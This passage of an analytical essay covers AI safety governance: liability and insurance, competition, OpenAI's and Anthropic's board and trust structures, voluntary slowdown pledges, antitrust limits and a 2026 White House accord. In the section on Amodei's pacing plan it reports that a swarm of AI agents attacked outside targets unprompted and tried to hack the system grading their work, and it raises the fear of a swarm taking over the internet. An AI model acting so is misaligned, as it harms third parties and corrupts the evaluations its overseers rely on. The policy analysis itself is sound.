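Insurance can turn this distant risk into an annual bill. Leaving aside its own costs, an insurer would charge the developer $400 million to cover the untested model, which had a 2% chance of failing, and $200 million to cover the tested one, which had a 1% chance. The developer would see the benefit of testing immediately, even if its managers tended to ignore a 2% risk. But this works only if the insurer can check the tests. If it charged the same premium either way, insurance would make the developer less careful, because someone else would pay for the failure.

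The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion could cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. That precaution would be worth $1 billion to society. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so the precaution is worth at most $50 million to it, a twentieth as much. Raising the damage to $2 trillion wouldn't make the precaution worth any more to the developer. A very valuable company has more to lose, and investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed. But most of that value comes from expected future sales, which could disappear in the same disaster.

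A government could require developers to buy insurance, as many require drivers to, but insurers can run out of money too. They usually rely on accidents being largely independent. If 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year from separate accidents, an insurer can expect about ten claims and pay out roughly $100 million. If they all use the same AI model, one fault might hit all of them at once. The insurer might then pay nothing for decades and $10 billion in a single year. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves, and it has no long record of AI failures from which to estimate the 1%. It would probably cap the cover, leaving the largest losses uninsured, and no policy could compensate anyone for human extinction.

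Smaller harms can also escape liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harms that are thinly spread, slow or hard to trace, and these are less likely to lead to lawsuits. Few people will sue over a loss of $20, even if ten million others have lost the same amount. If a harm takes years to appear, the company or the evidence may be gone by then. If victims can prove the cause in only one case in ten, a developer expects to pay for a tenth of the damage. In theory, courts could correct this by awarding ten times the damage in the cases that victims win, but awards that large would exceed the company's assets at a lower level of damage.

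Legislators also have to decide whether the developer or the business using its model should pay for accidents. Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability to the developer doesn't affect safety, because the developer raises its fees by the same amount. This result assumes that each side can pay and that both can bargain over the whole cost, including how much safety training the business does. If the business is a small firm that would go bankrupt, making the developer liable could matter a great deal. New liability encourages safety training by making each accident more expensive, but it also shrinks the market whose profits pay for that training. It is therefore most useful when training can prevent most of the accidents.

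### Rivals as a check on power

Apart from any effect on safety, the most obvious advantage of competition is lower prices. When Tsoy extends the model to several suppliers, firms pay lower fees but the amount of safety training stays the same. Having a better alternative gives a firm more bargaining power but doesn't change how much it gains from preventing another accident. This result requires that switching suppliers cost something, because otherwise the suppliers would undercut one another until they had no profit left and went out of business. The extension also leaves out the race to build the next AI model, in which more rivals usually mean more danger.

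People who fear that AI will concentrate power see a second advantage in having several developers. A sole developer could raise prices, refuse to serve its critics or build its owner's opinions into everyone's assistant. A state that owned the only developer could also abuse its position. When there are several developers, a customer refused by one can go to another, and researchers can compare their models.

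OpenAI's plans centre on distributing power widely. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that AI should be affordable and available to everyone, and that they don't want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". They argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while many people with access to AI can help defend against its dangers. They compare this to the seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests that made cars broadly beneficial. But they also describe commercial and national competition as hard to escape, and want an international organisation that could slow development when necessary.

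Cheap access to AI can give people useful tools without giving them control over the company that supplies them. A single developer could sell AI to everyone on Earth at a low price and still decide alone what the AI will refuse to do and when to release the next version. To limit that power, users need a competing developer they can switch to or a law that the company must obey.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, doubts that OpenAI wants such laws. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Opposing outside audits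 fits poorly with Altman and Pachocki's statement that public oversight matters, though a company may have honest objections to a particular bill.

Rivalry can also weaken a company's resistance to a powerful customer. Dubach recounts that Anthropic refused to let the American defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged this in court. Competition prevents any single AI company from dictating terms to an elected government, which people who distrust these companies may welcome. But it also lets a government switch to a less scrupulous developer, so one company's refusal protects the public only if its rivals refuse too.

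The existing developers are also less independent than one might expect from how many there are, since some rent chips from their competitors and nearly all rely on the same chip manufacturer. A supplier could do more damage to a developer by withdrawing its chips than a rival could by releasing a better model.

Competing developers may not stay close together. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, AI's contribution to AI research will determine the pace of progress. If AI made research ten times as fast, a company three months ahead of its rivals would be two and a half years ahead at the old pace. Its rivals might still sell cheap and useful models, but they could do little to restrain it.

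## Company structures meant to limit investors

A company's directors can fire its chief executive, delay a product or refuse to sign a contract for more chips. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, explains that in an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, can remove them and are the only people who can sue them for neglecting their duties. Directors therefore have good reason to put shareholders' returns first. Several AI developers have tried to weaken this incentive by giving a charity, a trust or the founders some of the shareholders' usual powers. How well that works depends on who appoints and removes the directors, what investors are owed, and who can go to court if the directors ignore the company's mission.

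### OpenAI as a charity with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity with no owners, and its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its directors chose their own successors. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

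Donors gave OpenAI, which began as a charity, about $130 million in all, far too little for frontier research. In 2019 the charity set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the charity. The charity's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. Investors could neither choose nor remove directors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without getting a seat on the board.

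The caps limited how much investors could eventually earn, but they did little to make investors patient. An investor capped at 100 times the original stake gains from every extra dollar of value until reaching that cap.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, he was set to return and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

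Nobody could formally overrule OpenAI's board, but it came under pressure from people who had no vote. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its models. If the directors had refused to give in, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff, while the same researchers built the same systems at Microsoft, a company with ordinary shareholders.

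The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. But many employees trusted him, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

It is also unclear how much safety concerns motivated the board. Fortune describes them as part of the reported reason. An outside law firm blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, and found that worries about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause. The crisis therefore showed that directors with a clear legal power could not use it against the combined wishes of their staff and their main supplier, but it did not directly test whether a board could halt a dangerous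 release. A board that could identify a specific danger might keep more of the staff on its side.

Some critics think such boards have too much power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure to that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board after the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. During a dispute over the board's political decisions, seven American states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Fried, a critic of that arrangement, told Fortune that the board's members could do as they liked and "couldn't easily be removed". Preventing investors from removing board members for being too cautious also makes it hard to remove foolish ones.

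### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI later proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation and end the charity's control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed that the charity would keep control.

Investors received ordinary shares without caps. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%. Under the old rules, if a first investor's $10 million stake had grown to $3 billion, the charity would have received $2 billion of it, whereas now the investor would keep it all. But the charity now shares in the company's value from the start, rather than only after investors reach their caps. The change probably benefits the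 charity if OpenAI does moderately well and costs it a great deal if AI becomes as profitable as OpenAI's founders once imagined.

The charity controls the company through special shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the charity's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the agreement doesn't describe that power as exclusive, so other shareholders may have it too. The company needs the charity's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. The charity's board can choose to give up the Class N shares.

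On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the rule for public benefit corporations, whose directors usually balance the two. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. But most important decisions involve both safety and money. When choosing whether to release a model in March or May, for example, the directors may consider lost sales if they treat the date as a commercial matter, but not if they treat it as a safety matter. The committee can settle the question by insisting on a delay, so the outcome depends heavily on who its members are.

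The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a member of the charity's board but only an observer on the company's. Within a year of the restructuring, one more of the charity's directors had to serve only on the charity's board. All the others may sit on both boards, so the charity's board can consist largely of the same people as the company board it supervises. Directors who sit on both must take annual training on how their two sets of duties differ.

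The charity also has a financial interest of its own. If delaying a release lowered the value of its original $130 billion stake by 10%, the charity would have $13 billion less for its work. Its directors might reasonably decide that the delay is worth the loss, but they now have a financial reason not to delay.

The attorneys general can enforce all of this, but members of the public can't. OpenAI must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Senior managers must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. However, the notice requirement doesn't cover model releases, and it gives the attorney general time to object but no veto. To enforce the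 agreement, the attorney general, an elected official with many other duties, would have to notice a problem, understand it and be willing to sue one of the state's largest companies.

Microsoft's influence comes from contracts. Under the 2025 deal, it kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). It gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, a commitment it must meet even if its board considers only the mission.

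### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charity and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a non-profit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not control it. Musk also had a commercial interest, since he had started a rival, xAI, in 2023.

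A nine-person jury in Oakland found that Musk had filed his claims too late, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, as AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the case. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding promise or whether its commercial growth had broken one.

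The trial revealed that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Keeping outside investors off the board does little to reduce financial pressure if the managers themselves hold very large stakes.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic had investors from the start and later added a body to safeguard its mission. Its stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's May valuation, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion.

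Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The company's board chose the first five in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Special Class T shares let the trust elect and remove a growing number of the company's directors. The original plan was for that number to rise from one of five directors to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

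*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that by October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. The trust's appointees gained a majority in April, when the fourth joined, but lost it a few weeks later, when one resigned in May. That seat was still empty in October, which left three trust appointees, two founders and a director elected by investors. The chief executive could usually break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

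To stop a release, the trustees would have to act through these directors. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If the directors it had chosen refused to act, the trustees could replace them, and the new majority could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might work if management were careless for months, but it could easily be too slow for a decision due in three days. Anthropic expects the trust to focus mainly on extreme, long-range risks and to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy.

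The trustees also need to be able to recognise a technical danger. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. In October 2026 the four in office were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust could hire technical advisers, but it would still have to judge between them and the company's experts.

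Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it reversible. Most changes need the trustees' consent, but large enough supermajorities of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without that consent. Anthropic did not publish the required percentages with its explanation. The company's certificate of incorporation contained no such override in early October, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how many shareholders it would take to remove the trust's powers.

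### What the listing changed at Anthropic

Anthropic divided its shares into five classes when it went public. The table combines the description in Anthropic's filing with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
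| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Investors have less power on the board than they had when the company was private. Before the listing, they elected one director. Now the trust chooses the majority and the founders effectively choose the rest. Holders of Class A shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote.

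Most of that power went to the founders. They hold a majority of the votes but own only about a tenth of the company, with about 240 million ordinary shares each. Such arrangements are common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. The arrangement protects the founders' plans from impatient shareholders, but it gives the public no protection from the founders, each of whom held shares worth about $23 billion after the first day of trading. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should weaken the financial motive without reducing their control.

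A majority of the founders must agree on how to use their votes. Otherwise, the votes from their special share are split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders. For example, if the founders were deadlocked over a merger that Class A holders favoured by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% would divide in the same proportion and the merger would pass. Class F disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic.

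Until then, by his reading of the filing, the founders and employees voting together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff and founders could win a similar dispute by voting. This would be a useful protection against reckless trustees, but it gives the deciding votes to people who own shares in the company and may have spent years building the model under dispute.

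The listing also made it much easier for shareholders to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit. In a listed Delaware company, holders of shares worth $2 million can bring such a case. That was about 20,600 Anthropic shares at the first day's closing price. A group worried about safety could afford that many, as could a fund that thinks the directors care too much about it. Both would find it hard to win, because the courts generally accept a decision by directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted rationally.

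Suppliers and lenders without votes can still apply pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12%. The 9% interest on the notes from Broadcom, a chip company, is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe almost $65 billion.

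In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the company would keep the power to pause a release if it missed a revenue target. Anthropic could probably afford to miss one target, since Google's $30 billion is less than a quarter of the cash Anthropic had before the listing, but a long pause would be harder to afford.

### DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

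DeepMind's founders sought more independence after Google bought the London laboratory in 2014. They spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to those that non-profits use, and argued that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without an agreement, The Wall Street Journal reported that May. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

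DeepMind had little bargaining power. Its parent owned all the shares, appointed the directors and covered the losses, and no outsider had a right to enforce the founders' hopes. The founders could have threatened to leave, but leaving would have meant losing access to Google's chips. Anthropic's founders were in a much stronger position when they designed their trust, because they still controlled the company and investors were eager to invest.

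Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid pressure from customers rather than from investors. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, started the company with two others in June 2024. They planned to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, so that short-term commercial pressure would not affect their work. Their investors included ordinary venture capital funds, so the plan depended on those investors staying patient. The company has announced no trust or charity that could protect it if they lose patience.

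Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and later hired away one of its co-founders, so having no products did not protect the company from competition for staff. It had raised about $3 billion by late 2025. Sutskever told Patel that November that this sum goes further than it seems, because larger rivals spend much of their money on serving customers. But at the rate Anthropic spent on developing future models in the first half of 2026, $3 billion would last less than two months. Unless Safe Superintelligence finds a much cheaper method, it will need far more money from investors who have seen no sales.

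Sutskever also told Patel that the company might release something earlier than planned, because the work might take a long time and it would be valuable for the world to see what powerful AI can do. Both are reasonable grounds for changing the plan, even without pressure from investors. But once the company has customers, it will have to consider what they want.

### Whether one careful developer can hold back the others

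Even directors who always put safety first control only one company. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (*Management Science*, 2025), the economist Joshua Gans concludes that such a company could not protect the public from its rivals' products.

Gans makes assumptions that favour the careful developer: the risks of AGI are real, safe AGI products are possible, and some funders will pay for them even if that reduces profit. In this analysis, the harm comes from unrestricted products that profit-seeking companies release. The careful developer could try to win customers away from these products once they exist, or try to discourage companies from developing them at all. Gans finds that winning customers away would be prohibitively expensive. Discouraging development therefore fails too, because companies needn't fear competition that the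 careful developer can't afford.

Suppose there are 100 million customers, each willing to pay up to $300 a year for an unrestricted AI and up to $200 a year for a safe one, which refuses some tasks. Either AI costs $50 a year per customer to run.

Suppose the careful developer arrives first and sells its product at cost, for $50. Each customer gets $200 of value and is $150 better off. A company with an unrestricted product can charge just under $150 and still leave each customer slightly more than $150 better off. It makes almost $100 profit per customer, or nearly $10 billion a year. If the product costs $20 billion to develop, the company recovers its money in a little over two years, so the careful developer does not keep it out by arriving first.

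Now the careful developer tries to win the customers back. The rival has already spent its $20 billion, so it would rather cut its price almost to $50 than lose the business. At that price, each of its customers is $250 better off. To match this, the careful developer must pay each customer $50 to use its product. Including the running cost, it loses $100 per customer, or $10 billion a year, and it can't stop without losing the customers again. Funders with $50 billion could cover these losses for five years.

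If everyone believed the threat of such a price war, the careful developer would never have to pay the subsidy, because no company would spend $20 billion to enter a market where it could never earn the money back. But a company that doubts that the funders will keep paying can enter anyway and wait for their money to run out.

The funders might also decide that the price war wasn't worth fighting. Spending $100 to prevent a customer of the unrestricted product from doing $30 of harm to other people is a poor use of charitable money. If the harm is $500, the subsidy is worthwhile, but the funders still have to find $10 billion a year. Gans's earlier working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, made the stronger claim that a socially minded developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted products. The published version bases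 its argument on the cost, which leaves open whether a funder as rich as a large government could succeed.

The result in the example depends on customers being willing to pay $100 less for the safe product. If they valued both products equally, the careful developer could match any price its rival could afford. Many businesses may value safety this much, because accidents cost them money. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack will always prefer the unrestricted product, and a small number of such people could do much of the harm.

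The law could also let the safe product compete when sold at cost, by taxing unrestricted products $100 per customer or by making their sellers liable for $100 of harm per customer. A careful developer could also keep rivals out if it controlled something they needed, such as a scarce kind of chip.

Gans's result concerns harm from products that people use, so it doesn't show whether a careful developer can reduce the danger inside its rivals' laboratories, for instance by sharing safety methods. In the example, sharing might be the better strategy. If $10 billion of research made the safe product as useful as the unrestricted one, the careful developer could spend the money once instead of every year and give the method to its rivals, who would then have much less reason to sell an unrestricted one.

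## Agreements and laws to slow all companies together

Developers know that a single careful company can't hold back the rest, and some account for this in their safety rules. By 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic cover what happens when a rival is less careful.

### Promises that depend on rivals

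In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

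Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The 2023 version had committed the company not to train more dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready. Under the new version, Time reported, Anthropic promises to "delay" development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, but no finding in it automatically stops a release.

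These clauses are at least candid, because a company that would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure misleads people by making one. But if every developer promised only to be a little more careful than the least careful one, that developer would set the standard for all. And if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to delay, because only one can be in the lead. With several companies a few months apart, each might sincerely believe it was behind.

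### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and points out that nobody has these tools, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

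The statement had 1,224 signatures within about a day. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%), with staff totals taken from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including Amodei, Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceXAI was missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

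The most common objection to any slowdown is that China would catch up. The signatories largely accept this, so they asked for an international effort. One wrote that it "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse. A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the American government would ever give an international body a say over a military technology. That may be right, but governments sometimes change their minds after a disaster, and by then it would be late to start working out how to inspect data centres. Dean Ball, a signatory from OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

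Other critics suspect bad faith. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown on 4 June, days after it filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also advertises it. But this commercial motive explains the company's report better than the employees' statement, whose signatories worked for several competing companies and often owned shares in them. Still, the signatories could ask for tools without giving anything up, so the statement is weak evidence of what anyone would sacrifice.

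The third objection is that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why the industry should police itself. How much a slowdown would help the leader depends on whom it binds. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If a rule holds everyone to half speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current position, and the leader will have advanced by then. If the rule binds only the leader, the follower catches up in a year. Amodei's later proposal would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so it would tend to preserve the order among the top few while letting smaller companies catch up.

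Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, had the opposite complaint. He thought the statement played down the danger and should have mentioned an option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with him about the danger but thought many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, asked for an actual slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within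 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some training after incidents with their agents. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the pauses. One popular commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the episode a possible success story but wished that next time the companies would pause before losing control of something.

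Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

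*'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia has an obvious interest in fast AI development because it sells the chips, though Huang could still be right.

At the end of November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for an American law:

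- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
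- The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without a law. It had put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff were moving from capability work to safety and security, and that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

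### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose work Gan used, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January will benefit from any better methods its staff find.

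Amodei, however, called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it could lose up to half of its lead through the delay, while the date at which the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous level would hardly change. A company that delays alone can therefore lose much of its lead for very little extra time, much as in Gan's model of one laboratory's restraint. The delay may still make Anthropic's own next model safer.

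Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the announcement. If the listing price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, the rise was worth about $260 billion. The shares had fallen below $83 the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. But the shares would be unlikely to have risen this much if investors punished every delay. Critics who suspect bad faith could reply that Anthropic sacrifices little by a delay that raises its share price.

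### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts apply it in two main ways. They judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually apply the "per se" rule to agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, condemning them without any such weighing because they are almost always harmful.

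In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. In an antitrust case, a court would probably apply the rule of reason to an arrangement like that. If the two companies agreed to release nothing before a set date, they would be restricting output, and a judge might refuse to consider whether the delay improved safety. Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason, because the test concerns competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

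Felstead applies the law to four ways of pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. In each of them, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails.

| How developers come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause if any party's model fails | High, because a court may apply the per se rule |
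| Each hires the same auditor and promises to pause if it reports that another's model has failed | Considerable, though fixed, objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

The argument for the shared auditor relies on an analogy with sport. Courts let teams agree on the size of the pitch and the number of players, because without such rules there would be no game to sell. The analogy is imperfect, since developers already sell AI without pausing together. To use it, developers would have to argue that the next generation will be too dangerous to sell without common rules.

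Six days after Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The law forbids agreements, but the Supreme Court has held that companies do not necessarily have an agreement just because they act alike. The subscribers will therefore need evidence that the executives made commitments to one another, not just that each publicly endorsed the same idea.

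Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance from federal antitrust regulators would probably be enough for companies to share test methods or incident reports. It would do less to protect an agreement to slow down, because state attorneys general and private customers can also sue, and a federal regulator's opinion doesn't bind them. Only Congress could remove that risk, by exempting such agreements from antitrust law. But an exemption that let executives discuss release dates would also give them an opportunity to discuss prices, and customers could end up paying more. It would also only permit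 a slowdown, so any company could refuse to join, or leave once the others had slowed. A law that required the slowdown would avoid both problems, since companies that pause to comply with a law don't violate antitrust rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company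 acts on them.

The board committee could matter a great deal, because directors could hear bad news without relying on the chief executive to pass it on. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside auditor who reported to directors might have made those warnings harder to ignore.

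But the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so it carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. It also does not limit speed. A company could double its research effort the next day and still comply, as long as its controls kept up. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common safety standards, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies taking responsibility.

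The government has a separate arrangement for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June. It too is voluntary, and it is confidential. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish it. Parekh recounts that in June the government withdrew Anthropic's best models for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. The government needs a public standard for when it will withdraw or restrict models, because without one companies and voters can't tell a safety decision from a political one.

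### What state laws require

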